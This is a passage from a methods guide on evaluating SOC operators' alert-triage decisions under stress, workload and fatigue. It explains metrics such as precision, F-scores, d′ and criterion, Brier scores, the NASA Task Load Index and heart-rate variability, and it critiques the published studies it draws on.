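| False-alarm rate (F) | Share of harmless alerts called attacks | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are correct | 94.7% | 97.3% | 98.0% |
| Precision | Share of "attack" verdicts that are correct | 25% | 40% | Undefined |
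| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0 |

Stress makes the operator miss three more attacks, yet accuracy, precision and F1 all improve. Accuracy is the worst measure of the three because an operator who did nothing would score highest. F1 does not have this flaw, but it is still higher under stress because the large fall in false alarms outweighs the additional missed attacks.

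Whether the stressed operator does better than the calm one depends on how serious each type of error is. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) treats triage as a cost-sensitive problem because a missed attack and a needless investigation are not equally serious. If a miss counts k times as much as a false alarm, the calm operator's errors total 4k + 49 and the stressed operator's total 7k + 20. The totals are equal when k is about ten, and the calm operator does better when k is higher. Dividing each total by the number of alerts gives the cost-weighted error. Researchers should choose k before they see the results, or show the results for a range of values.

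Another option is Fβ, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight. With β = 3, the calm operator scores 0.65 and the stressed one 0.61, which reverses the order. The inputs to such a score are worth checking, however. *SIR-Bench* reports an F3 of about 0.86 for experienced analysts, but it replaces precision with the share of harmless alerts correctly dismissed. Analysts who catch 87.5% of attacks and dismiss 75% of harmless alerts score 0.86 by this method. If only 2% of alerts were attacks, their precision would be about 7% and their standard F3 about 0.40.

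Comparing precision between tests is also misleading, because precision falls when attacks become rarer, even if the operator behaves identically. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) recruited participants, mostly through university courses and mailing lists, and randomly assigned each to one of two sets of 50 suspicious logins. Half of the alarms were false in one set, and 86% were false in the other. Mean precision was 0.80 in the first group and 0.42 in the second, which Layman and Roden interpreted as a benefit of fewer false alarms.

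But overall accuracy was almost the same (0.75 and 0.76). The group averages imply that participants escalated about 28% of the false alarms in the first group and about 23% in the second. If the second group had matched the first group's hit and false-alarm rates, its precision would have been about 0.31. The change in the mix of alarms can therefore explain the whole fall in precision without any decline in participants' judgement.

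Averages over different types of alert can also mislead. In a test of *ContextBuddy* (2025), an AI assistant for investigating alerts, unaided participants scored 65.4% overall but 0% on false positives. With one form of assistance, they scored 86.5% overall and 53.8% on false positives. The percentages are consistent with 13 people each judging one alert of each type, so the zero may reflect a single confusing alert. Using several alerts of each type and testing them beforehand would help. *Cry Wolf* checked how difficult each of 73 alarms was and how well it separated stronger participants from weaker ones.

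Researchers also need a rule for scoring missing answers. Moosmann and colleagues counted three skipped cases as failures and reported 60 correct verdicts out of 72, or 83%. Leaving them out would have given 87%. Layman and Roden excluded "I don't know" answers, which made little difference because they were only 0.9% of decisions. In a SOC, an attack can continue if nobody judges the alert, so an unanswered alert about a real attack should normally count as a miss.

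### Separating sensitivity from criterion

When a stressed operator catches fewer attacks but also raises fewer false alarms, stress may have made attacks harder to recognise, or the operator may only want more evidence before escalating. Signal detection theory separates the two explanations.

The theory assumes that every alert gives the operator some amount of evidence for an attack. Harmless alerts produce a range of values, which form a bell curve, and attacks produce another bell curve that is centred higher. The curves overlap because some backup jobs look like ransomware and some ransomware looks like a backup job. The operator says "attack" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them:

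d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. A d′ of 0 means the operator can't tell attacks from harmless alerts. A positive c means the operator tends to judge alerts harmless, and a negative c means the operator tends to judge them attacks.

For the calm operator, z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.05) = −1.64, so d′ is about 2.49 and c about 0.40. For the stressed operator, z(0.65) = 0.39 and z(0.02) = −2.05, so d′ is about 2.44 and c about 0.83. Sensitivity (d′) is almost the same under stress, but the operator requires much more evidence (higher c).

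The distinction affects what a manager should do. Better information or training might help an operator who can't recognise attacks, while one who has become too reluctant to escalate may need different instructions. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a similar problem in factories, where quality inspectors find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The cause is usually a change in criterion, which remedies aimed at sensitivity would not fix.

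A high criterion isn't necessarily a mistake. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) explains that the best cut-off depends on how common attacks are and on the value of each outcome. If correct decisions cost nothing, the operator should say "attack" when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from an attack as from a harmless event:

β = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

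The base rate is p, and the corresponding criterion is c = ln(β) / d′. When the base rate of attacks is 2%, the calm operator's criterion is best if a miss is about 18 times as bad as a false alarm, and the stressed operator's is best if a miss is about six times as bad. Researchers who add extra attacks to a test should therefore expect operators to use a different criterion from the one they use in normal work.

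*'Give Me Structure'* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) provides a real example of a difference in sensitivity. Five junior analysts at a commercial SOC followed a new four-stage procedure for investigating alerts, and five did not. The researchers planted attacks among ordinary alerts, and a senior analyst labelled a sample of 50 without seeing the juniors' answers. The analysts using the procedure correctly escalated 39 of the 44 alerts that deserved it, and the others escalated 29 of 44. Each group wrongly escalated 3 of 56. Pooling each group's verdicts gives a d′ of about 2.82 with the procedure and 2.02 without it. If the procedure had only made analysts more willing to escalate, false alarms would probably have risen too. However, the first five recruits all received the procedure and the next five did not, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

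### Assumptions and small samples

The formulas assume that both curves are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that if either assumption fails, d′ changes with the criterion even when the overlap between the curves stays the same. Researchers can't test these assumptions using only simple "attack" or "harmless" verdicts. Unequal widths are a serious concern in security because attacks may well vary more than harmless alerts, since some are noisy and others nearly invisible.

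Confidence ratings let the researcher check the assumption of equal widths. If operators rate each alert on a scale from "certainly harmless" to "certainly an attack", the researcher can calculate H and F with the cut-off between each pair of neighbouring steps. Plotting H against F gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with nine points for a ten-step scale. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen harmless alert, and it doesn't depend on the operator's criterion. If the researcher plots z(H) against z(F), a straight line with a slope of 1 supports the assumption.

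Rates of 0 or 1 need a correction because their z-scores are infinite. The log-linear correction adds 0.5 each to the number of hits and false alarms, and 1 each to the number of attacks and harmless alerts. Another correction replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of attacks for the hit rate and the number of harmless alerts for the false-alarm rate. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the log-linear method may work better, and its advocates apply it to all operators, including those without extreme rates.

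Corrections can produce odd results when attacks are rare. With the log-linear method and a false-alarm rate of 5%, an operator who catches 20 out of 20 attacks gets a d′ of about 3.6, but one who catches five out of five gets only 3.0. The person who dismissed all 1,000 alerts gets 1.3, despite showing no ability to tell attacks from harmless alerts. Most researchers set d′ to 0 when both rates are 0 or both are 1, which is clearly right here.

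The larger problem is that there are only 20 attacks, so the 95% confidence interval for the calm operator's d′ runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.1. If the operator's two sessions used separate sets of alerts, the data would be compatible with anything from a fall in d′ of about 0.9 under stress to a rise of about 0.8. Even the rise in c would be borderline. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of an AI model that assesses damaged buildings, classifies a change as a pure shift in criterion when c changes by more than 0.10 and d′ by no more than 0.10. That rule would be far too strict for a single operator and 20 attacks.

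Testing more operators on more attacks helps, but averaging their hit rates can distort sensitivity (d′) when their criteria differ. The tutorial *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) shows how to estimate signal detection measures with regression instead. A multilevel version can estimate each operator's sensitivity and criterion together with the average effect of stress.

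### Speed and accuracy

Researchers should record when an alert arrives, when the operator opens it and when the operator decides. The time from arrival to opening measures how long the alert waited in the queue, and the time from opening to decision measures how long the investigation took. A few decision times are usually very long, so the median is more informative than the mean. Leaving out unfinished alerts would make operators look faster, because the slowest investigations would be missing from the data.

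Operators can often save time by settling for less evidence (the speed-accuracy trade-off), so a faster operator is only better if their accuracy doesn't fall. In the study by Layman and Roden, the group with more false alarms took 21.4 seconds per alarm on average, compared with 15.6 in the other group, and was no more accurate. But false alarms might simply take longer to judge, and the study didn't compare decision times for true and false alarms.

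Combining speed and accuracy into one number is unwise because it can reward careless decisions. In the invented example, someone who dismissed an alert every two seconds would make 1,764 correct decisions an hour. A better method is to give operators comparable alerts with different deadlines, perhaps one, three and ten minutes, and plot d′ against the time allowed. Software that improves operators' judgement should raise d′ at a given deadline. If it only encourages them to hurry, they will decide sooner but be no more accurate than they would have been without it in the same time.

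### Confidence

An operator's confidence matters because colleagues act on it. The operator is well calibrated if about 70% of the alerts they rate as 70% likely to be attacks turn out to be attacks. The Brier score measures the average squared error of such probabilities:

B = (1/n) Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²

For each alert, pᵢ is the stated probability of an attack, and oᵢ is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Giving a harmless backup job a 60% chance of being an attack adds 0.36 to the sum of squared errors, and giving it 90% adds 0.81.

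When attacks are rare, the Brier score can make operators look more skilled than they are. An operator who says "2%" for all 1,000 alerts in the example is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.0196, but hasn't distinguished any alert from another. The researcher should use that score as the baseline and report an operator's improvement on it as 1 − B/0.0196, where B is the operator's Brier score. An operator who scores 0.012 improves on the baseline by about 39%. The researcher could also report how often alerts at each stated probability were attacks, because the average doesn't show whether an operator is overconfident about the few alerts that matter.

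Many studies measure confidence on a vaguer scale. Layman and Roden's participants rated confidence in their verdicts from one to five, and the average was 3.84 in both groups. That fits the groups' nearly equal accuracy, but a rating of four doesn't correspond to a particular probability, so the ratings can't show whether participants were overconfident. Confident analysts can also perform poorly. Moosmann and colleagues describe one who expressed high confidence and finished in 18 of the 30 minutes allowed, but never looked at the detailed fields in the alerts and was among the three weakest.

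### Decisions with more than two options

An operator looking at the finance laptop can wait for more evidence, escalate the alert or isolate the machine. Calling each choice simply right or wrong would treat a needless escalation as being as bad as leaving ransomware to spread. The researcher can instead assign a loss to each combination of action and truth, as in this invented example:

| What is on the laptop | Wait | Escalate | Isolate |
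|---|---|---|---|
| Backup job | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Ransomware | 100 | 40 | 5 |

The operator's score is the average loss. Based on the losses in the table, waiting has the lowest expected loss if the chance of ransomware is below about 1.6%, escalating is best from there to about 10%, and isolating is best above that. Different losses, such as those for a payroll server, would change these thresholds.

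Signal detection measures need two categories, so the researcher has to merge some of the options. *FearCaut-Qwen* uses a three-colour rating of buildings and compares red with yellow and green combined. For the laptop, the researcher could compare isolating with all the other options, then do the same for waiting. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same formulas to a language model's decisions about whether to act. The model scores a hit when it acts and should, and a false alarm when it acts and should not. Each comparison has its own d′ and c, but neither measure captures the full consequences of choosing the wrong action.

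It also helps to ask operators separately how likely an attack is and what they would do about it. Canfield and colleagues (2016) make this distinction for suspicious emails in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*. With the losses above, an operator who thinks there is a 15% chance of ransomware should isolate the laptop, even though it is probably running a backup job. A researcher who recorded only the decision to isolate might conclude that the operator had mistaken the backup job for an attack.

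### Sound decisions that turn out badly

Suppose the operator finds a backup job scheduled for three o'clock, sees that the file activity matches it, and decides to wait. Experts who see the same evidence put the chance of ransomware at 1%. Waiting then has an expected loss of 1, compared with 1.39 for escalating and 5 for isolating, so waiting is the right decision. If the laptop does have ransomware, the actual loss is 100.

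The researcher should still count the case as a missed attack in the hit rate, because changing the ground truth would make the test worthless. The researcher should also score the quality of the operator's decision separately, by comparing the expected loss of the chosen action with that of the best action available. Wojton and colleagues likewise list the optimality of decisions, error rates and timeliness as separate measures of human performance.

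Experts who know how a case ended may find it hard to judge the decision fairly, so they should see the case only as it stood when the operator decided, and estimate the chance of an attack independently. The case file should include everything the operator read and anything else they could have looked up in time. Otherwise, an operator who decided badly because they didn't check an available record could get credit for a sound decision. The analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study often complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the database of machines.

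Correct verdicts can also come from poor reasoning. Of the 60 correct verdicts in that study, only 22 came with a correct explanation. In one case, 11 of the 12 analysts recognised a false alarm but only one could properly explain why it was harmless. Some may have been guessing, though experienced people can also recognise a familiar pattern without being able to describe it in the few minutes available. Testing analysts on alerts that look similar but have a different cause would help to distinguish guessing from recognition, because a guess that "this looks normal" would more often be wrong.

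## Measuring stress, workload and fatigue

A researcher running a real test has to check that operators are stressed, rather than assume it as in the example of an operator who catches 16 attacks when calm and 13 under stress. A short deadline may frighten one operator and not another. If accuracy doesn't drop, the researcher needs to know whether the operator coped with the stress or never felt any. Workload and fatigue need checking too.

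Researchers can ask operators how they feel or record their physiological responses. The usual instruments differ in what they miss and in how much they interfere with the operators' work.

| Instrument | What it records | When to use it | What it misses | How it disturbs the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Task Load Index | Self-rated demands, effort, frustration and success | Straight after a block of work | Short peaks within the block; tiredness | Very little, if it comes afterwards |
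| Samn-Perelli fatigue scale | How awake or tired the operator feels | Before and after | Impairment that the operator hasn't noticed | A few seconds |
| Heart-rate variability | Variation in the time between heartbeats | At rest, then throughout | The cause of a change; brief events | A chest strap, or a finger sensor that hinders typing |
| Skin conductance | Sweating, usually on the hand | At rest, then throughout | Whether the arousal is pleasant or unpleasant | Electrodes on the fingers hinder typing |
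| Cortisol | A stress hormone, usually in saliva | Before, then several times over the following hour | Anything that comes and goes within minutes | Operators must stop to give samples and limit food and drink |
| Pupils and blinks | Pupil size; how often and how long the eyes close | Throughout, in steady light | Whether the operator understood what they saw | Special glasses or a camera, and time to calibrate them |

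### Questionnaires

The NASA Task Load Index, which the US space agency developed, is a popular measure of workload. Operators rate the mental demand (M), physical demand (P) and time pressure (T) of the work, their success (S), their effort (E) and their frustration (F). The researcher converts each rating to a scale from 0 to 100 and takes the average:

W = (M + P + T + S + E + F) / 6

The performance rating in the NASA Task Load Index is reversed, so operators who think they did well get a low number. An older version of the index gives more weight to the ratings that mattered most in the task. Dykstra and Paul (2018), in *Cyber Operations Stress Survey (COSS)*, recommend reporting the plain average, or raw score, together with the six separate ratings. The separate ratings are useful because very different jobs can produce the same average. An operator racing through simple alerts might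 give 90 for time pressure and 30 for mental demand, while one investigating a single strange login might do the reverse. Extra staff might help the first operator but do little for the second.

The US Air Force created the Samn-Perelli scale to check how tired pilots were before a flight. It has seven descriptions, from "fully alert, wide awake" to "exhausted, unable to function effectively". People who have slept badly for a week often stop noticing how impaired they are, so the researcher should also ask how long operators slept and when they woke up.

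Neither questionnaire measures stress properly. The closest item is the index's frustration rating, which uses one score for how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed the operator felt. An operator bored and annoyed by false alarms could give the same rating as one terrified of losing the company's files. A separate question about stress avoids this ambiguity.

Operators should rate their stress and effort before they learn how well they did. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, reports that people may overrate their grasp of the situation after succeeding at a task and underrate it after failing. Ratings of stress and effort could easily have the same problem.

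Burnout questionnaires measure strain that builds up over months. Thimmaraju, Rispens and Ahn (2025), in *Human Performance in Security Operations*, used one to survey 19 people involved in security operations and found high work-related burnout in six. But 18 of the 19 were chief information security officers recruited through a conference, and only five to eleven people answered each burnout question. The results are therefore weak evidence about operators on shift. Thimmaraju and colleagues add that no public dataset from SOCs links wellbeing to performance.

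### Body signals

A heart that beats 60 times a minute doesn't beat exactly once a second. The gaps between beats vary by tens of milliseconds, and they tend to vary less when a person is under strain or thinking hard. One common measure is the root mean square of successive differences:

RMSSD = √[Σ(gᵢ₊₁ − gᵢ)² / (n − 1)]

Here gᵢ is the length of the ith gap and n is the number of gaps. Successive gaps of 800, 850, 810 and 860 milliseconds differ by 50, 40 and 50, which gives an RMSSD of about 47 milliseconds. A real calculation uses several minutes of heartbeats.

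Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms*, used heart-rate variability to study the operators of Australia's electricity market, who each work in front of seven screens. They preferred it to recording brain activity, which needs electrodes on the scalp and is more prone to interference when people move. By their measures, load was higher during unexpected events on the grid than during normal operation. Heart-rate variability suits such comparisons between long stretches of work, but it can't give a separate value for a triage verdict that takes 20 seconds. Moens and colleagues note that in short tasks the heart doesn't have time to settle into a stable response. Talking, standing up, coffee and physical fitness also affect the result.

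Skin conductance responds much faster. Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, usually within a few seconds of something startling, so a researcher with synchronised clocks could see whether an operator reacted when the ransomware alert appeared. Good news would produce a similar signal, though, and the signal also drifts with room temperature. Since operators need their fingers for typing, the electrodes are better placed on the sole of the foot.

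Cortisol responds slowly to stress. Its level in saliva typically peaks about 20 to 40 minutes after a stressful event starts, by which time an operator may have handled a dozen alerts. It therefore suits studies of a whole exercise better than studies of individual decisions. Cortisol is also high after waking and falls during the day, so an operator who gave samples at eight in the morning and four in the afternoon could seem to have relaxed during a stressful shift. Researchers can reduce this problem by also testing the same person at the same time on a calm day, but night shifts disturb the daily rhythm.

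Pupils widen with mental effort, but they respond far more strongly to light. An operator's pupils will shrink when they switch from a black terminal window to a white web page, even if they are thinking just as hard. People tend to blink less during demanding visual work, while long, slow blinks suggest sleepiness. Moens and colleagues report that eye tracking is less reliable outside the laboratory because the lighting varies, and that it is uncomfortable for people who wear glasses.

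The evidence for body signals as a whole is encouraging but patchy. Afzal and colleagues cite a review of 91 studies that tried 78 measures of mental load. About 72% of the studies found the measures promising, but researchers still have to show that these measures work across different experiments.

### The Cyber Operations Stress Survey

Dykstra and Paul built their survey for operators at the US National Security Agency (NSA), where it had to be quick enough to use during real operations. Before an operation, operators rated their frustration and their fatigue, using a 20-point version of the Samn-Perelli scale for fatigue. Afterwards they rated both again and completed the rest of the Task Load Index. The first ratings matter because an operator may arrive tired or already frustrated by something else. The researchers also asked when operators had got to the office, when they had last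 had a day off and how well the team had worked together. They dropped a question about caffeine after finding no link with stress or fatigue in a pilot study.

In four studies at four NSA sites, 126 operators completed 361 surveys. Operations lasted 5.12 hours on average. Fatigue rose by 16%, frustration rose by 12%, and the mean raw workload score was 44.55 out of 100.

In *Understanding Cognitive Stress in Tactical Cyber Operations*, a presentation of the same results, Paul and Dykstra report that average fatigue rose from 6.19 to 9.47 on the 20-point scale, and average frustration from 6.57 to 9.02. The 16% and 12% increases are therefore shares of the whole scale. Relative to operators' starting levels, fatigue rose by about 53% and frustration by about 37%.

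A more serious problem is that the workload score of 44.55 counts success as added workload. The six average ratings in the presentation are 9.49 for mental demand, 4.33 for physical demand, 6.41 for time pressure, 14.2 for success, 10.01 for effort and 9.02 for frustration. Their mean, converted to a 100-point scale, is exactly 44.55. But a high success rating on this survey means the operator did well, so it should lower the score. Reversing that rating brings the score down to about 38, which matters when comparing 44.55 with results from the standard index.

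Operators felt more tired and frustrated after these operations, and the change in fatigue is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the statistical tests treat the surveys as independent and operators completed nearly three each on average. Paul and Dykstra conclude that the operations cause stress, but the studies had no comparison group, and five hours of ordinary desk work would also tire people. The evidence is weaker still for the presentation's claim that fatigue and frustration "begin to compound" after five hours. It compares operations shorter and longer than five hours, and the longer ones would look worse even if fatigue rose at a steady rate.

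For anyone designing a test, the most useful result is that operators' ratings of their own success had almost no straight-line relationship with their ratings of mental demand (a correlation of −0.034), effort (−0.009) or time pressure (−0.022). A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none. Only frustration had a clear link with self-rated success (−0.315). Mental demand and effort were correlated with each other, as one would expect (0.686).

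Operators who had a hard time were about as satisfied with their performance as those who had an easy one. They may have worked harder during difficult operations and kept their results up, or their work may have got worse and they didn't notice or didn't want to admit it. Dykstra and Paul suspect that the mission-critical setting, where operators feel they can't fail, influenced the ratings, which were high, averaging 14.2 out of 20. The survey can't separate these explanations because it has no independent record of how well anyone did. Paul and Dykstra's remark that operators "always pull through" rests entirely on the operators' own opinion. A test also needs to record hits, false alarms and decision times.

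Dykstra and Paul also note that these were tactical operators, who use cyber capabilities to achieve a specific effect on a network, for example by breaking into an organisation to test its defences. This work requires speed and precision, and the risk of detection grows with time. SOC operators mostly monitor and sort alerts and, in Dykstra and Paul's view, face little time pressure unless they discover an attack in progress. The questionnaire can be useful in a SOC, but the NSA averages are not a benchmark for SOC operators.

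For comparison, Dykstra and Paul cite raw workload scores of 56.94 for a simulated incident response, 51.94 for triage and 40.04 for escalation. The triage and escalation scores come from the same study, but elsewhere Dykstra and Paul say it found that workload increased from triage to escalation. This contradiction makes the figures an unreliable basis for deciding what workload is normal.

Scores on the index are useful for comparing the same operators under different conditions, such as with and without the automated defence. However, no score is a proven threshold for danger. In their presentation, Paul and Dykstra ask whether 44.5 is a lot and reply that this is the wrong question. A SOC that had its software take over whenever an operator's score passed 60 would have no scientific reason for choosing 60.

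Researchers who want to use the survey are better off with NSA's separate *Cyber Operations Stress Survey* form, because the copy printed in the 2018 paper has a mistake. Its post-operation section asks how tired people are "before the operation".

### Heart rate and judgement among Norwegian cadets

Resting heart-rate variability also differs between people, and some researchers treat it as a sign of how well a person can regulate attention and emotion. In *Neurophysiological and emotional influences on team communication and metacognitive cyber situational awareness*, Ask, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested whether resting heart-rate variability was related to how Norwegian military cadets handled a cyber exercise. They recruited 36 cadets and analysed data from 32.

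Two days before the exercise, the researchers took heart measurements from each cadet, who sat alone for seven minutes with sensors on three fingers. They took none during the exercise, so the study doesn't show how the cadets' bodies reacted to stress. For three days, from eight in the morning to ten at night, the cadets investigated an intrusion in teams of six. Every morning they used simple pictures to rate their mood, how activated they felt and how in control they felt, and they predicted how well they and their team would do. Every evening they rated the demands of teamwork and answered four questions about the attack, including how far it had got and how urgently someone needed to act.

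The researchers measured how well cadets judged their own understanding by comparing the morning's prediction with the evening's answers:

Judgement error = (percentage correct − predicted percentage)² / 100

For a cadet who got 25% right, the error is about 20 if they predicted 70% and 0.25 if they predicted 30%.

The cadets whose heart-rate variability was above the median reported lower communication demands than the others (p = 0.006). The questionnaire recorded the demands each cadet felt, and nobody counted messages or conversations, so the result does not establish that these cadets imposed fewer demands on their teams, which is how Ask and colleagues describe them. The result also depends on splitting the cadets at the median. The correlation between reported communication demands and each cadet's actual heart-rate variability was not significant (p = 0.142).

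The findings on judgement are mixed too. Cadets in the upper half made smaller errors in judging their team's understanding (p = 0.017), but not clearly smaller errors in judging their own (p = 0.175). When the researchers used each cadet's actual heart value instead of the split into halves, the link with self-judgement was significant only if they left out the question about how far the attack had got, a question they thought might be too easy.

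Mood may also explain why cadets with higher heart-rate variability seemed to judge their own performance better. They were less cheerful, and less cheerful cadets predicted lower scores. Low predictions were likely to be more accurate because the cadets got only 10% of answers right on the first day, 27% on the second and 33% on the third. The exercise also assessed leadership, so some cadets may have been predicting something other than their answers to four questions about an attack.

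Ask and colleagues suggest that the findings could support using body measurements in recruitment. The evidence is far too weak for that, because the study had 32 cadets who worked in shared teams, it used many statistical tests, and its results change with the method of analysis.

### Situational awareness

The cadets were judging their situational awareness, their grasp of what is going on around them. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. With the finance laptop, this means noticing the odd login and the encrypted files, realising that they belong to one intrusion, and foreseeing that the attacker will move on to the file server. An operator who supervises an autonomous defender also has to know what the software has done and what it is about to do.

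Endsley's method of testing this is to freeze the task. The researcher stops the simulation at an unexpected moment, hides the screens and asks questions such as these:

- Which machines has the software isolated?
- Does the login belong to the same attack as the encrypted files?
- Which system will the attacker reach next if nobody acts?

The simulation then continues, and the researcher checks the answers against its records. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* recommends clear questions about things that matter to the operator, with answers that are plainly right or wrong. The third question above has such an answer only if the attacker follows a script.

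Moens and colleagues report that the freezing method detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. The others had, for example, frozen the task only once or twice, asked questions only at the end, or merged all answers into one score. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, pilots in a flight simulator answered 38 questions in six pauses of up to five minutes, turning away from the displays to write. That is a good number of pauses, but they came at fixed points after each part of the flight, and the researchers added all the answers together. Random pauses would have made it harder for pilots to prepare, and a separate score for each level of situation awareness would have shown whether they missed facts or misunderstood them.

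The 94% figure may be too high, because Endsley carried out much of the research that supports the method and studies that find no difference are less likely to be published. Still, the alternatives look worse. Asking questions while the task continues and the screens stay visible detected expected differences in only 64% of studies, perhaps because operators can look up the answer or wait for a quiet moment before replying. It also harmed performance or raised workload in six of 15 studies, while none of 11 studies found such harm from freezing the task, although other reviews regard freezing as intrusive. People's ratings of their own awareness mostly don't match their answers to factual questions, and may reflect confidence more than knowledge.

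Eye tracking can show that an operator looked at an alert, but looking at something or clicking on it doesn't prove that the operator recognised its importance (Nikolov, Perez and Mees, 2024, *Evaluation of Cyber Situation Awareness*). Moens and colleagues found that measures of where people look sometimes agreed with direct tests of awareness, but pupil size and blink rate did not.

A working SOC can't pause an attack to ask operators questions, so this kind of test needs a practice network, often called a cyber range. In *A 3D mixed reality visualization of network topology and activity*, Ask, Kullman and colleagues (2023) used network data from the Locked Shields 2022 exercise. They had 22 cadets work in pairs to look for signs of an attack for about two hours. Some pairs wore headsets that displayed the network as a three-dimensional object, and the others used ordinary software and a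 paper diagram. The headset pairs had better situational awareness and felt less burdened by communication, but their decisions were no better. With only 11 pairs, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in decisions.

Awareness and good decisions are only loosely related. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate link between awareness and task performance. *Situational Awareness as a Measure of Performance in Cyber Security Collaborative Work* found only a weak link among teams in a student cyber defence competition. An operator may fully understand an attack but lack the authority or skill to stop it, or may isolate the right machine by luck. Awareness scores can help explain why decisions went wrong, but they can't replace a score for the decisions.

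### A minimum set of measures

A small study can manage with a few minutes of questions. Before each session, operators should give a Samn-Perelli fatigue rating, say how long they slept and have been awake, and rate their current stress from 0 to 10. Afterwards, before they see any results, they should repeat the fatigue and stress ratings, rate their stress at the most stressful moment, and complete the Task Load Index. The researcher should keep all six Task Load Index ratings and log every decision, with its time and whether it was correct.

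A study of stress should add a heart monitor, with five minutes of rest beforehand and a calm session for comparison. If the researcher wants to know why operators make mistakes, the simulation should also pause several times at random. These pauses give operators a rest, so the researcher should mark them in the heart recording and leave out the minutes around them. Pupil measures and cortisol aren't worth the trouble for most tests of this kind.

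Questionnaires and body signals will sometimes disagree. Afzal and colleagues recommend using both because each can help researchers find weaknesses in the other, but neither is the true measure of stress. Suppose an operator rates their stress as 3 in both a calm and a difficult session, while RMSSD falls from 48 to 30 milliseconds. The operator may be hiding the stress, especially if a manager will see the answers. Or the difficult session may have involved three phone calls, and talking changed the operator's breathing and therefore the heart signal. The researcher can check for the effect of talking by including phone calls in the calm session too.

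The opposite pattern, a high rating with a steady heart rate, may result from timing. An operator who remembers one awful minute will give a high rating for the worst moment, but that minute hardly affects heart rate averaged over an hour. If the rating was for workload or fatigue instead of stress, the two measures may not conflict.

If checks like these don't explain the difference between the measures, the researcher should report both results and limit the claim to what they support. "Operators reported more stress, but their heart-rate variability did not change" is a valid finding. Averaging the two measures into a single stress score would hide it. Choosing the more convenient measure after seeing the data would be worse, so the researcher should name the main measure in advance. Decision scores can't show which measure is right, because operators may decide well under stress or badly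 when relaxed.

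## Testing accuracy under time pressure, overload and long watches

To find out how stress, workload and fatigue affect operators' decisions, researchers give operators comparable alerts in calm conditions and under pressure, then compare the scores. It is best to change one kind of pressure at a time. If a test combines a short deadline, constant phone calls and a night without sleep, nobody can tell which caused the mistakes.

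### Producing pressure and checking that it worked

| Pressure | How to produce it | Evidence that it took effect | What can confuse the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Less time per alert than operators take when calm | Higher ratings of time pressure; faster decisions | Unanswered alerts |
| Alert volume | More alerts per hour | Higher workload ratings; a growing queue | A change in the share of real attacks |
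| Interruptions | Scripted calls or messages that need an answer | Time taken to return to the alert | Lost working time |
| High stakes | A bonus, or a senior colleague who watches and asks questions | Higher stress ratings; a change in heart signals | Extra effort |
| Sleep loss | Tests after a normal night and after a short one | A sleep log; higher fatigue ratings | Time of day |
| Long monitoring | An unbroken watch with alerts of constant difficulty | Higher fatigue ratings at the end | Practice; knowing that the end is near |

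A pilot study helps to set the deadline. If operators take a median of eight minutes per alert when nobody hurries them, a four-minute limit is likely to feel short, while a twelve-minute limit would hardly bother them. Interruptions use up time as well as attention, so if phone calls take six minutes out of an hour-long session, the researcher should extend the session by six minutes to keep the working time the same.

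High stakes are the hardest pressure to imitate because participants know the simulated company isn't real. Adding stakes with a bonus or a watching manager can make people try harder and do better. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of emergency medical services, notes that short, intense stress can help or harm performance depending on how the person appraises the situation.

Evidence that a pressure took effect should be separate from the accuracy score. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, made a drone surveillance task harder by dimming the light in virtual reality, and took slower and less accurate responses as confirmation that workload had risen. The task clearly became harder, but lower accuracy can't be both the proof that the pressure worked and a finding about what pressure does. A workload rating would have avoided this circularity.

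The researcher shouldn't drop participants whose ratings don't rise, because the rest of the pressure group would no longer be comparable with the calm group.

The results also depend on which decisions the test includes. *From 911 to Hospital* cites research in which high stress did not impair well-rehearsed checklist steps but did worsen overall performance, communication and memory of the case. A SOC test that scored only whether operators followed the steps for isolating the finance laptop might therefore show no effect, even if stress had impaired their judgement about whether to isolate it.

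### Consent, stopping and recovery

Before they agree to take part, operators should know how long the test lasts, what kinds of pressure it involves, what the researchers will record and who will see the results. They don't need to know when an attack will come. Operators may find it hard to refuse a test their manager supports, so the manager shouldn't learn who declined or how any individual scored.

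Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*, told their 25 participants that they could withdraw at any stage and have their data erased, but none withdrew. Participants received a $50 gift card for each hour-long task they completed, which gives someone who feels unwell a reason to carry on. Paying participants for the time they spent would remove that reason.

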